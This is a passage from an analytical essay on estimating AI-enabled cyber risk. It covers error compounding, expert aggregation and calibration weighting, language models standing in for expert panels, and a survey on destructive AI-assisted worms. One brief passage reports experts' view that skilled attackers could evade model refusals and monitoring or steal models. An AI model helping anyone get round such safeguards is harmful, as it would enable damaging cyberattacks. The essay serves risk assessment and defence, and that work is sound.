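Multiplying the factors also multiplies their errors. For example, an expert who overstated each of the four factors by 25% would estimate annual damage at 2.44 times its true value (1.25⁴). If the same expert were 25% too high on two factors and 20% too low on the other two, the total would be exactly right. The main danger is therefore a belief that pushes every answer the same way, which a general view that AI is overhyped, or that it isn't, could easily do.

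The probabilities of an attack's steps multiply too, because the gang has to succeed at all of them. If an attack has six successive steps and the gang has a 60% chance at each, the whole attack works 4.7% of the time. At 70% per step, it works 11.8% of the time, about 2.5 times as often. Many people would have trouble telling a 60% chance from a 70% chance. In SaferAI's baseline, each of the five attack steps put to the panel has a most likely value of at least 50%, and these values multiply to about 11%.

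Multiplying is also correct only if each number is the chance of success *given that the earlier steps worked*. SaferAI asks for the chance given success at the previous step, but an expert can easily forget this condition, and that can change the result a lot. Suppose half of all gangs are skilled and complete any step 90% of the time, while the other half manage 30%. An expert asked about each step in isolation would correctly answer 60% every time, and six steps would again give 4.7%. The true figure is about 27%, because the skilled gangs get through all six steps more than half the time. Most gangs that reach the second step are skilled, so the right answer for that step is already 75%.

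Some errors cancel out when the result is a ratio. An expert who overestimates the number of gangs by 25% both with and without AI still gets the uplift right. But SaferAI's panel supplied only the figures with AI, so there was no particular reason for the errors in those figures to match the errors in the figures without AI.

### Mean, median or geometric mean

The pooled results still have to become one headline number. Suppose five experts estimate that a model multiplies annual damage by 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3 and 20. These invented answers have three reasonable summaries:

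| Summary | Result | If the last expert had said 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Median (the middle answer) | 2 | 2 |
| Geometric mean (the fifth root of the product) | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Mean | 5.5 | 9.5 |

If each expert is equally likely to be right, the mean of their estimates is the correct multiplier for expected damage. The median misses a one-in-five chance of a 20-fold increase, which is a serious risk. But if the expert who gave the 20-fold estimate misread the question, that mistake accounts for most of the mean. The geometric mean treats estimates that are ten times too high and ten times too low as equally large errors, which suits multipliers. It also gives the same result whether the analyst combines the experts' estimates factor by factor or combines their totals. However, it doesn't measure expected damage, so it isn't comparable with a budget in dollars.

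SaferAI reports mean damage with AI divided by mean damage without it. For the human panel, the mean lay above the middle half of the results, so more than three quarters of the draws fell below the headline figure. The figure depends heavily on a minority of very high draws, though that doesn't make it wrong. Murray and colleagues plot the middle half of the results alongside the mean, so readers can at least see the skew.

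Pooling whole distributions avoids the common mistake of averaging the ends of the experts' ranges. If one expert says 10% to 20% and another says 60% to 70%, averaging the ends gives 35% to 45%, a range that leaves out everything either of them considered plausible. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that in 18 of 33 expert studies, a statistical test at the 5% level rejected the claim that ranges combined this way were accurate. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found that the median of an equally weighted pool gave predictions 29% better than a simple average of the experts' medians.

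### Weighting experts by a test

SaferAI's random draw gives each expert a weight of one ninth. This is sensible if nobody knows who the better judges are, but it assumes that the experts' differences in judgment are small or impossible to measure. The main alternative is the *classical model*, which the risk analyst Roger Cooke and colleagues developed in the late 1980s. Analysts also ask the experts test questions whose answers the analysts already know, and give more weight to the experts who do well on them.

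For each test question, an expert states three values, and should think there is a 5%, 50% and 95% chance that the truth lies below them. The three values create four bins. Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert will find 5% of the true answers in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. The *calibration score* compares these shares, *p*, with the shares that actually occurred, *s*, over *N* questions:

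*T = 2N × Σ s ln(s / p)*

The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large by chance. This probability comes from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

In an invented test of ten questions, Ana's bins contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true answers, and Ben's contain 3, 2, 2 and 3. Ana's 90% ranges contained the true answer eight times out of ten, slightly less often than they should have, and she scores about 0.83. Ben's contained it four times, and he scores about 0.002.

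The *information score* measures how concentrated an expert's distributions are, compared with an even spread over the whole plausible range, with narrower ranges scoring higher. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration multiplied by information, so even if Ben's information score is twice Ana's, she gets more than 99% of the weight. The method deliberately gives calibration more influence. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* explains, in connection with a World Health Organization study of foodborne disease, that even a twofold difference in information is very noticeable. Calibration scores often differ by factors of thousands, so an expert can't make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

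Analysts usually also give no weight to experts who score below a cut-off, which they choose to maximise the combined forecast's score on the test. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) reanalysed 45 studies with 453 experts and found that 75% of the experts had calibration scores below 0.05. The weight typically went to the best one or two people in each panel. Applied to SaferAI's panel of nine experts, the method might produce a group figure that reflects only one expert's opinion.

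### Does it beat equal weighting?

Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 of 45 early studies, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) gives two good reasons to discount this result. The analysts compared the two using performance weighting's own formula, calibration times information. They also tested them on the same questions they had used to set the weights, which gave performance weights an advantage.

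A fairer comparison sets the weights on some test questions and scores the forecasts on others. Robert Clemen tried this in 2008 by leaving out one question at a time. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* (Lin and Cheng, 2009) used the same technique on 40 studies and, according to Colson and Cooke, found no significant difference between the two kinds of weighting.

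Cooke objects that leaving out one question is biased against his method. Suppose one expert says that a coin lands heads 80% of the time, and another says 20%. The coin lands heads and tails equally often, so both experts deserve equal weight, and together they correctly give 50%. If the analyst leaves out one of the tails, the remaining record has one more head than tails, which makes the first expert look four times as credible as the second. The reweighted pair gives tails a probability of only 32%, and the analyst then tests them on the missing tail. Leaving out a head likewise lowers their probability for heads to 32%. The example uses a simpler weighting rule than the classical model, but the bias is real because removing an answer always favours the expert who got it wrong.

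Colson and Cooke therefore split each study's questions in every possible way, using about 80% to set the weights and the rest to score the results. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good. Its combined score averaged 1.44 times that of equal weighting, down from 3.36 times before the questions were split. In one study, of experts in San Diego, equal weighting won on every split.

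This answers the objection about reusing questions, but not the one about the formula. Performance weighting scored higher overall because its distributions were about twice as informative, even though its calibration score was only roughly 75% of the equal-weight score. Colson and Cooke consider that a small loss, given how widely these scores vary, and for many purposes they may be right. The trade is less attractive for an estimate of AI uplift, because a risk figure with a falsely narrow range could do more harm than one with a wide range that reflects the real uncertainty.

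Other measures give performance weighting some support. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi found that it improved predictions by 58% over averaging medians, twice the gain from equally weighted pooling. In computer simulations that Calleo scored with a separate measure of forecast error, performance weights without an optimised cut-off reduced error by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. Performance weights with the optimised cut-off, which put nearly all the weight on one or two experts, reduced error little or not at all. But *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams and Wilson, 2020) cites several studies in which equal weights did about as well as the alternatives or only slightly worse.

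The value of performance weighting probably depends largely on the panel. Colson and Cooke found that it did best where the top expert was well calibrated, which makes sense because it relies on giving more weight to good judges, and some panels have none. It also helps less when the experts are about equally good. For a panel of nine untested experts, mild weights seem easier to justify than a system that might give seven of them no weight.

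### Which test questions could serve for AI uplift

A test question should come from the experts' own field, and the experts shouldn't know the answer. The analysts may know it already or learn it later. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*, for example, the facilitator asked about past changes in food prices to find out whom to trust about future ones. Uplift has no such record, but several kinds of question come close:

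- **Cybercrime figures.** Experts could estimate next year's ransom payment rate or the number of attacks per gang. This tests their knowledge of criminals, but someone could do well on it while knowing nothing about AI.
- **Benchmark results.** Experts could predict how many tasks the next model will solve. This tests the opposite kind of knowledge.
- **Realistic attack tests.** Before the UK's AI Security Institute ran GPT-6.2 Astra against its simulated company network, a panel could have estimated how many of the 12 runs would succeed. This is closer to the question of what benchmark skill is worth in practice, though it involves no human attacker.
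- **Controlled uplift studies.** Experts could predict the difference between participants with and without AI before the results come out.

Only the last of these measures uplift itself, and such studies are slow and expensive, so a usable test would need a mixture.

Ten questions about AI may contain much less information than ten independent questions, because a single surprise can affect all of them. If the next model turns out far stronger than anyone expected, every expert's estimates will be too low on every question about it, and even a well-calibrated expert will fail the test. Calleo found this problem in three studies, on political violence, on terrorism and conflict, and on oil and economic growth, which asked about similar quantities in different regions and periods. Their 18 to 21 questions were worth only about 11 to 13 independent ones, although the exact number depended on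 how Calleo modelled the connections between them. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them is worth more than about 15 independent ones.

Questions about different models, different kinds of attacker and different years would reduce the overlap. Ten questions with three values each would add only 30 numbers to the 400 that SaferAI already asked each expert for. SaferAI also gave the panel some simple calibration exercises as training, so adding a scored test would have been a small change.

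Such a test would be useful even if SaferAI kept the equal weights, because analysts can score the pooled forecast the same way they score one person's. If eight of the ten true answers fell above the pool's median, a reader would have some reason to suspect that the panel was underestimating AI.

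## Language models in place of experts

SaferAI asked each of its nine experts for 400 numbers about one ransomware scenario, and its other eight scenarios needed thousands more estimates. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) say in *Scalable Delphi* that a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, and that experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. Developers may have replaced the AI model in question by the time such a study ends. Lorenz and Fritz re-ran SaferAI's ransomware panel with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in place of the experts, and the run took 11 minutes and cost $11.

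Most of SaferAI's published results, including the finding that current AI gives the most uplift to amateur phishing, therefore come from simulated experts. The number of questions will probably grow. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about SaferAI's approach, describes plans to add evidence from simulated networks and incident trackers, because the risk models depend on only two benchmarks.

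### Five profiles, one model

Murray and colleagues wrote profiles of five imaginary security specialists with different skills. The specialists in the version that Lorenz and Fritz adapted are a defender, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a former intelligence analyst, and a compliance officer. For each estimate, SaferAI gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 one profile, the baseline, and the hardest benchmark task that the hypothetical attacker's AI could solve.

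The prompt then required the model to break the benchmark task into steps and rate their difficulty, consider what an AI at that level could do, make a first estimate, examine what its range implied, and give final numbers, in that order. SaferAI used only one round because a second had made little difference in early trials. One human expert checked all the results for implausible values, but such a check is unlikely to catch an estimate that is 50% too low.

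SaferAI also used Claude Sonnet 4.5's Cybench score to define "current" AI, so the model was partly estimating how much a model like itself would help criminals. That probably gave it no special insight, since most of what a language model learns about AI comes from text about older systems.

### Close on probabilities, far apart on quantities

SaferAI could compare the simulated experts with real ones only on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of crime groups, were often lower than the human ones, by as much as 70%. The human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was much larger than the simulated experts', in some cases more than ten times as large.

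The agreement on probabilities is less impressive than it sounds, because the 100% ceiling leaves little room to disagree. The baseline for encrypting files was 80%, so anyone who expected AI to help had to answer between 80% and 100%, and someone who always wrote 90% would be within ten percentage points of all of them.

The number of groups, the attempts per group and the damage per attack probably account for most of the gap in total risk. If the simulated experts' estimates were 55% lower for each of these quantities, total risk would be about 11 times lower. Estimates 6% lower for each of the five attack steps would reduce the overall chance of success by only 27% (0.94⁵ ≈ 0.73).

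Murray and colleagues say the simulated results for total risk may be systematically too low. That is true if the humans' estimates are closer to the truth, but the comparison can't show whether they are.

The simulated experts also disagreed less than the humans did. Murray and colleagues suggest that they may have genuinely agreed or that their profiles may have been too similar. The second explanation seems more likely, since one model wrote all the answers. The human panel's estimates of total risk developed longer tails as the imagined AI became more capable. The simulated panel's uncertainty followed no clear pattern and was lowest for current AI.

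### When more capable AI seemed to reduce risk

Some of the simulated estimates fell as the benchmark task got harder, even though the prompt stated that the AI could also solve every easier task. The model may have responded to how relevant each task seemed to the attack. Murray and colleagues also consider that the model's estimates might reflect the tasks' difficulty more accurately than SaferAI's ranking. The human estimates rose more steadily, perhaps only because the humans saw all five tasks at once.

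In two scenarios, espionage by a top-level state team and ransomware against large firms, current AI appeared to make total risk lower than it would be without AI. The estimates were lower partly because the simulated experts argued that current tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. This is possible, though a capable team would presumably stop using a tool that made its work worse.

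The rest came from the width of the ranges. SaferAI's baselines often have a long upper tail, and the simulated experts tended to replace them with narrower, more symmetrical ranges. For instance, the baseline of 1, 10 and 40 crime groups has a mean of 13.5 if the ends are absolute limits. Suppose a simulated expert thinks AI will raise the most likely number from 10 to 12, and gives a range of 10 to 14. The mean falls 11%, to 12, even though the expert predicted a 20% rise in the most likely number. Several factors with the same problem can outweigh a real increase elsewhere.

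This error is easy to notice when the risk falls below the baseline. In other scenarios, it could equally have turned a large increase into a small one, and nothing would look wrong.

### Testing the method on known answers

Lorenz and Fritz set out to test simulated panels more systematically in *Scalable Delphi*. Fritz also co-authored SaferAI's cyber risk paper, so the two projects aren't fully independent. Language models play every part in their Delphi study, including the mediator that summarises the five simulated experts' answers and reasons between rounds. The panel's estimate is the mean of the final answers.

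For the February 2026 version, Lorenz and Fritz tested how well GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 could predict AI agents' scores on three security benchmarks with published results. They hid one agent's score, showed the panel the other scores and descriptions of the agents, and asked it to predict the hidden score. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was between 0.87 and 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. In a later version of the paper, the average error on Cybench was 4.5 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 4.9 for Opus.

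The models don't seem to have simply remembered the scores. They were off by 18.9 and 13.4 points when asked to recall the Cybench results without seeing the other agents' scores. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names and descriptions from the Cybench data, the correlation dropped to around zero or below, so the models were using that information.

The comparison with simpler methods is weaker. For two of the benchmarks, the only simpler method tested was to predict each hidden score as the average of the remaining scores. Hiding a high score lowers that average and hiding a low one raises it, so the predictions always have a correlation of exactly −1 with the true scores, and almost any other method would do better. A better baseline would place each agent's score between those of slightly older and slightly newer agents.

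One of the simulated experts reasoned in much this way when estimating GPT-4o's Cybench score. It placed the older OpenAI model below Claude Sonnet 4.5 but "clearly stronger than o3-mini (22.5%)", and settled on about 30%. Lorenz and Fritz call the estimate reasonable, but Murray and colleagues give the score as 12.5%. Most of the panel's estimates were much closer. Still, this expert's explanation sounds well informed, and a reader who didn't know the score would have no reason to doubt it.

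These tests are good evidence that language models can predict benchmark scores from other benchmark scores. But SaferAI needs to know how much an AI model with a given benchmark score would help a ransomware gang, and none of the three benchmarks contains information about that.

### Matching one panel and missing another

Lorenz and Fritz used language models to repeat an earlier SaferAI study, in which two human panels had estimated the chance that attackers with AI would succeed in developing malware. GPT-5.1's answers differed from Panel A's by an average of 5.0 percentage points, while the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. Opus's answers differed from Panel A's by 12.8 points and were generally higher.

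GPT-5.1's estimates were 5.0 points from Panel A's, which puts them at least 11.6 points from Panel B's. If Panel B was more accurate, the close match with Panel A is not a good result.

Lorenz and Fritz also replaced the five specialist profiles with five copies of a general "superforecaster" profile. The estimates changed by only 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the Delphi structure matters more than the profiles, but the test kept that structure, so it can't show how much the structure contributed. The small change suggests that five profiles add much less variety than five people would.

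Differences between language models can be far larger. In the later version, Lorenz and Fritz gave both models SaferAI's ransomware questions. The table shows the median answers for AI at the highest capability level. The last row is the product of the two rows above it and is meant as a rough guide.

| | Baseline | Human panel | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
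| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Total attempts per year | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

Changing the language model multiplies the estimated number of attacks by about 19. SaferAI found that its simulated experts gave more cautious estimates than humans, but Opus's estimates on these questions are far less cautious. An analyst therefore can't correct for the bias of simulated experts by adding a fixed percentage.

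The written reasons don't explain the difference. Both models' reasons included the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a crowded criminal market, but their estimates were very different. Lorenz and Fritz found that, across all the human and simulated answers, the kinds of reasoning used explained only another 1.8% of the variation in estimated uplift once they had accounted for the panel and the question.

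The panels also interpreted one question differently. According to SaferAI's worksheet, 30% of victims pay a ransom and those who pay hand over about $550,000, so the average over all victims is $165,000. The human experts answered for paying victims only. In each simulated panel, four of the five experts started from $165,000 instead. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question to ask clearly about payers, every simulated expert started within 6% of $550,000.

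This may explain part of the gap that SaferAI found. The $165,000 average is exactly 70% less than $550,000, which matches the largest shortfall that Murray and colleagues report. The match could be a coincidence, since SaferAI used a different model. But SaferAI's baseline for this factor is the $165,000 average, so if it used the human answers without adjusting them, ransoms would seem to have more than tripled even if AI had no effect.

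Discussion didn't fix the misunderstanding. One simulated expert in the Opus panel had read the question as the humans did and answered $575,000. After seeing a group average of $254,000, it called itself an outlier and cut its answer to $275,000. The panel came closer to agreement by dropping the reading that Lorenz and Fritz consider correct. Across both rounds, about half of the simulated experts' written reasons mentioned the group's average or feedback, compared with 0.6% of the humans'.

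### What agreement can prove

Lorenz and Fritz accept that nobody can check the final risk estimates directly. They require an estimator to perform well on known quantities and respond sensibly to evidence, and they count agreement with humans as additional support. These tests are a fair way to rule out bad estimators, but an estimator can pass them all and still be wrong about crime.

If a simulated panel is 5 points from a human panel on average, their average errors can differ by at most 5 points. The simulated panel is therefore off by at most 7 points if the humans are off by 2, but by at least 15 if the humans are off by 20. Agreement with the humans shows that the simulated panel is accurate only if the humans are accurate, and SaferAI has no measurement of the humans' accuracy. The malware study offers limited evidence on this. Its two human panels were 16.6 points apart on the same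 questions, so at least one of them was off by 8.3 points or more on average.

Agreement between a panel of language models and a panel of security experts should add less confidence than agreement between independent sources, because the models learn from the same industry reports and news stories that the experts read. If those reports exaggerate how often ransomware gangs succeed, both panels will probably exaggerate it too.

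A language model that disagrees with experts isn't necessarily wrong. In *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Hansen, Kazinnik and colleagues (2025) used a language model to simulate economists, based on the characteristics of real survey participants and the economic data available at the time. The simulated forecasts resembled the human ones but were often more accurate, especially over longer periods. The researchers could check accuracy against the economic figures published later. If they had measured only agreement with the human forecasts, they would have counted every improvement as an error.

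Research from later in 2026 has not closed this gap for cybersecurity. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, lists validation among the field's open questions. It also describes how hard it is to get well-calibrated estimates from human specialists, whose answers are the standard for judging simulated ones.

*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2026) compared six language models with six people who work in security monitoring centres. The models gave consistent answers when asked repeatedly, but their answers differed systematically from the humans', varied less and clustered around the middle. The sample was tiny, the models were mostly old, and the questions concerned AI use in the respondents' workplaces, which a model can't infer from a job description.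 The study is therefore better evidence about how little the models' answers vary than about how well models estimate risk.

Giarimpampa and colleagues conclude that simulated experts are useful for trying out a survey and suggesting hypotheses, but shouldn't replace real ones. For example, a trial run costing about $11 could have exposed the ambiguous wording of the ransom question before nine specialists spent weeks on their answers.

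## Asking about the same risk in two ways

Analysts can test whether a panel's estimates are *coherent* even when nobody knows the right answer. If experts estimate a risk once as a whole and once in parts, the parts should combine into something close to the whole. If they don't, at least one of the estimates is wrong. A panel can pass this test and still be wrong, but a failure shows where to look for the mistake. SaferAI couldn't run the test on its nine experts because it never asked them to estimate the whole risk.

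Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, asked for both. They work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit, and ran their survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. A worm is malicious software that spreads between computers by itself. The survey was about worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data, such as WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry did about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion.

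Both worms used attack code written by the US National Security Agency that had leaked only weeks earlier. Halstead and Righetti call such code an "elite exploit". It needs no action by the victim, gives the attacker extensive control, and works against more than ten million systems. They think writing one is by far the hardest part of making a destructive worm, so AI that could do it would remove the main obstacle.

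### Two waves and one imaginary study

The researchers invited 33 people and paid participants an average of about $700. In the first wave, in July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and 8 experts replied, though two of the experts answered a shorter version. In the second wave, in December 2025 and January 2026, 13 superforecasters and only 4 experts replied. The experts were people the researchers could easily reach, and some had already commented on drafts of the report. Everyone received a 16-page summary of the evidence, without the researchers' own estimates. Unlike SaferAI's panel, the participants held no discussion.

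Respondents considered two scenarios. In the baseline, AI stops improving. In the other, a study at the end of 2025 finds that frontier AI enables 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers (OC2) to write an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. Halstead and Righetti call this result "Elite Exploit Uplift". The second scenario also assumes that anyone can download the AI model and that it has no safeguards.

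The imaginary study is much easier to picture than SaferAI's hypothetical AI models because it specifies the attackers, the task, the time and the success rate.

In both waves, respondents estimated the parts of a risk model, over a period of three months in the first wave and a year in the second. The model has five classes of attacker, one for each of RAND's levels. For each class, respondents estimated *capability*, the chance that its members could make such a worm in that time, and *willingness*, the chance that at least one member would release one if able to. Multiplying the two gives the chance *p* that the class attacks. The five classes then combine as follows:

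*chance of at least one attack = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)*

If one class has a 10% chance of attacking, another has 20% and the rest have none, the total chance of an attack is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%. Adding the chances would give 30%, which double-counts the cases where both attack. The last step is to multiply the total by the damage from one attack. The authors supplied that figure themselves, as a range from $1 billion to $150 billion, because they considered it more a question of economics than of computer security.

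The model covers only the first major worm of the year because that attack would change the chances of the next one. Companies might improve their defences, or other attackers might copy it. The model is also deliberately simple. Halstead and Righetti cite evidence that simple models usually forecast at least as well as complex ones when data are sparse. Each extra factor would also bring another error into the multiplication.

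The direct questions came only in the first wave. Respondents estimated the chance that a single worm would do at least $10 billion of damage in 2026, and the total damage they expected from all data-damaging worms that year.

### Matching ratios and conflicting dollars

| Direct estimate for 2026 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage, with uplift | 41% | 15% |
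| Increase over the baseline chance | 3.5 times | 3 times |
| Expected damage from all such worms, baseline | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected damage from all such worms, with uplift | $67 billion | $33 billion |

Expected damage rises by a factor of 4.5 for the median expert and 3.3 for the median superforecaster. Both groups therefore estimate that uplift would multiply the risk by roughly three to five, whichever direct question they answer, and this consistency is a reason to trust the ratios.

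The dollar figures agree much less. When asked directly, the median expert estimated that uplift adds $52 billion a year, and the median superforecaster estimated $23 billion. In the risk model, uplift adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion. Some of the gap is justified because the model counts only the first major worm, while the direct question covers all of them. But a government deciding whether to spend $15 billion a year on prevention could reach opposite conclusions from the two methods.

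Halstead and Righetti think the direct estimates of baseline damage are the problem. Since 2009, two data-damaging worms have each done at least $1 billion of damage. That is a rate of about 13% a year, and average damage on the order of $1 billion a year. The respondents' baselines are 10 to 15 times higher. Smaller worms are unlikely to account for the difference, because worms spread exponentially and so the few largest should cause most of the damage. Halstead and Righetti therefore call the baseline estimates implausible and give more weight to their other methods.

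The historical average is a weak standard, though, because when a few extreme events do most of the damage, a 17-year record will often contain none of the worst ones. WannaCry stopped early because a researcher found a kill switch in its code after seven hours. Halstead and Righetti think that a worst-case version of either worm could have done about $100 billion of damage. If one of them had, the average since 2009 would be over $6 billion a year, and a baseline of $10 billion would look high but not absurd.

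The respondents' own answers are better evidence against the baseline. If 41% is a 3.5-fold increase, the median expert's baseline chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage was about 12%. The median superforecaster's was 5%. Under the paper's assumption that such a worm would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion, these chances imply expected damage of $2.4 billion and $990 million a year. Yet the same groups, in the same wave, put total damage at $15 billion and $10 billion. If worms that large did all of that damage, the average one would have to cost about $125 billion by the experts' figures and $200 billion by the superforecasters'. Either respondents expected the typical large worm to cost more than the paper's $100 billion maximum, or they expected a great deal of damage from smaller worms, or their answers are inconsistent.

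The form of the question probably contributed. Respondents divided their probability among ranges of damage, and the researchers multiplied each probability by a damage figure and added up the results. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance to damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, and the median expert gave almost the same. That 0.1% alone adds between $1 billion and $10 billion a year to the total, which is at least as much as the whole historical average. Few people have a firm sense of the difference between 0.1% and 0.01%, but here it can change the total by billions of dollars. Respondents could adjust the calculated total, and the published figures are the ones they confirmed, so the arithmetic doesn't fully explain the result.

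The question about the chance of a $10 billion worm was better. NotPetya is the only worm since 2009 that comes near that size, which gives a rate of about 6% a year. The two groups' baselines, 5% and 12%, are reasonably close to that rate.

### Similar totals, different attackers

Halstead and Righetti find that they, the experts and the superforecasters broadly agree on the size of the risk, mostly within a factor of ten, but disagree a lot about where it comes from. The table shows how both can be true. It multiplies each group's second-wave median baseline answers for writing an elite exploit, doing the rest of the work, and being willing to attack.

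| Baseline chance of a major worm attack in a year | Authors | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced criminal and terrorist groups (OC3) | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 11% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran (OC4) | 1.3% | 8% | 12% |
| The most capable states (OC5) | 2.9% | 32% | 5% |
| At least one of these | 4% | 38% | 26% |

These figures are rough because a product of medians can differ from the median of the products. The paper simulates full ranges instead. The table omits lone hackers because they add almost nothing without AI.

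The totals in the bottom row are fairly close, at 38% for the experts and 26% for the superforecasters, but the two groups disagree about which attackers the risk comes from. In the experts' estimates, about four fifths of the risk comes from the most capable states, while in the superforecasters' estimates most of it comes from criminal groups and second-tier states. Their figures for OC3 groups differ by a factor of several hundred.

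Estimates of attackers' willingness explain much of this. The median superforecaster thought there was a 90% chance that at least one OC3 group would release a destructive worm if it could, the median expert said 60%, and the authors said 4%. The authors reason that criminal gangs want money and avoid the kind of attention that a global worm attracts. The gang behind Conficker, a worm that infected about ten million computers from 2008, never used it for a major attack for this reason. For OC5 states, the experts' estimate was 35%, far above the superforecasters' 5% and the 3% from the authors, who count one such attack in 26 years.

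Within each group, people disagreed even more. Willingness estimates for every class ranged from close to 0% to more than 60%. Some experts gave OC4 states a 1% to 5% chance of being able to write elite exploits, while several others gave them more than 50%. The experts' median on that question was 27%, but with only four experts, the median is the average of the two middle answers, so it may not match what any of them believed.

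Where the evidence on capability was ambiguous, Halstead and Righetti also moved their own estimates roughly into line with the survey, so their agreement with the panel on those questions isn't independent confirmation.

The source of the risk affects what should be done about it. Respondents expected that refusals and monitoring would mainly stop less skilled attackers, and that sophisticated ones could get around these safeguards or steal the model. Someone who thinks most of the danger comes from lone hackers should therefore value the safeguards more than someone who worries about Russia, even if both gave the same figure for total damage.

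If damage from major worms ranges from $1 billion to $150 billion and is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, a little over half of major worms would do at least $10 billion of damage. Combined with the table's estimates, this implies a baseline chance of such a worm of about 20% for experts and 14% for superforecasters. These figures are about two to three times as high as the direct answers from the first wave, which were 12% and 5%. With so few respondents, and half of the experts gone by the second wave, the gap could come simply from who replied.

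### Whether to take a risk apart

People often contradict themselves when they answer both ways. In *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024) asked 96 people three questions about what somebody else would do, such as whether the British prime minister Theresa May would call an election within 30 days. Participants first gave a probability. They then estimated the lowest chance of success at which she would go ahead, and her actual chance of success. Someone who thinks May would act on a 40% chance of success, and that she has a 60% chance, should think she will probably act. Nearly 64% of participants gave a probability that contradicted their other two estimates at least once. Answering the original question again afterwards removed few of the contradictions.

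Estimating someone's willingness to release a worm is the same kind of judgement about another person's decision. The participants weren't security experts, and the contradiction between the two answers doesn't show which is worse, but it makes relying on either one alone risky.

SaferAI defended its choice of narrow questions in the comments under its online post about the method. A critic there had suggested asking experts directly how much annual harm an AI model would cause, given a full account of what it can do. The critic's main objection was that a chain of multiplied factors leaves out the things that matter most. If attacks become very profitable, many more criminals will attempt them. If damage gets bad enough, companies will spend more on defence and governments will step in. An expert who gives one overall figure can allow for these reactions, at least roughly, but a risk model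 with separate, fixed factors can't.

SaferAI answered that its experts found narrow questions easier to reason about and easier to agree on. It also cited a textbook that refers to studies from 1988 to 1996 in which more detailed questions led to better judgements, but accepted that those studies might not apply to its kind of model. The critic thought easier agreement was a bad reason to prefer narrow questions, because if experts agree on every part but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together, and the organiser's model hides that disagreement. SaferAI replied that experts asked for a total may imagine different attacks, and that narrow questions show whether they disagree about the facts or just the scenario.

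The worm survey shows that both are partly right. The critic's worry about structure is justified, because the formula treats all the hackers in a class as equally capable, which is hard to reconcile with a study in which only a quarter of them succeed. The median superforecaster gives an OC2 hacker who already has an elite exploit a 7% chance of managing the rest of the work. With uplift, the chance of doing everything is therefore 25% × 7%, or 1.75%. In the formula, this becomes a 1.75% chance that all OC2 hackers can do it and a 98.25% chance that none can, so uplift to these hackers raises the superforecasters' total only from about 26% to 27%.

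But respondents thought there were between 10,000 and 100,000 OC2 hackers. If the two skills are unrelated, 1.75% of even 10,000 people is 175 people who could make a destructive worm, and only one of them would need to release it. The direct answers, which roughly tripled, seem more accurate here. Some of that increase may also come from stronger attackers, since several respondents pointed out that AI good enough to help an OC2 hacker would help them too. Halstead and Righetti say in a footnote that, in retrospect, it might have been better to model the number of attackers separately.

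A model can also omit a whole route to harm. This one leaves out worms that rewrite their own code as they spread, which might not need an elite exploit. In June 2026, Mogensen reported in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* that researchers had built a prototype that learns as it spreads. A respondent could have allowed for such worms when estimating total damage, but not when estimating the model's factors.

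The survey also supports SaferAI's case, because the worst answers were direct estimates. Nobody could have traced the $15 billion baseline to its cause from the total alone. The total would also have hidden the disagreement over OC3 groups, which researchers could investigate, for example by studying why Conficker's makers held back. The sensible course is to ask for both direct and detailed estimates and treat a large gap between them as a reason to go back to the experts. SaferAI said it would like to use direct estimates to correct its detailed ones but hadn't yet had the time or money.

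Any such comparison needs the same people to answer both sets of questions at about the same time. In the first wave of the worm survey, experts answered both, but the questions about the parts covered three months and those about the total covered a year. The second wave extended the questions about the parts to a full year, but only half as many experts replied, and it left out the direct questions about the total. There was also no discussion, so nobody could show respondents where their answers conflicted and ask which one they wanted to keep.

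### Forecasts that may never get a score

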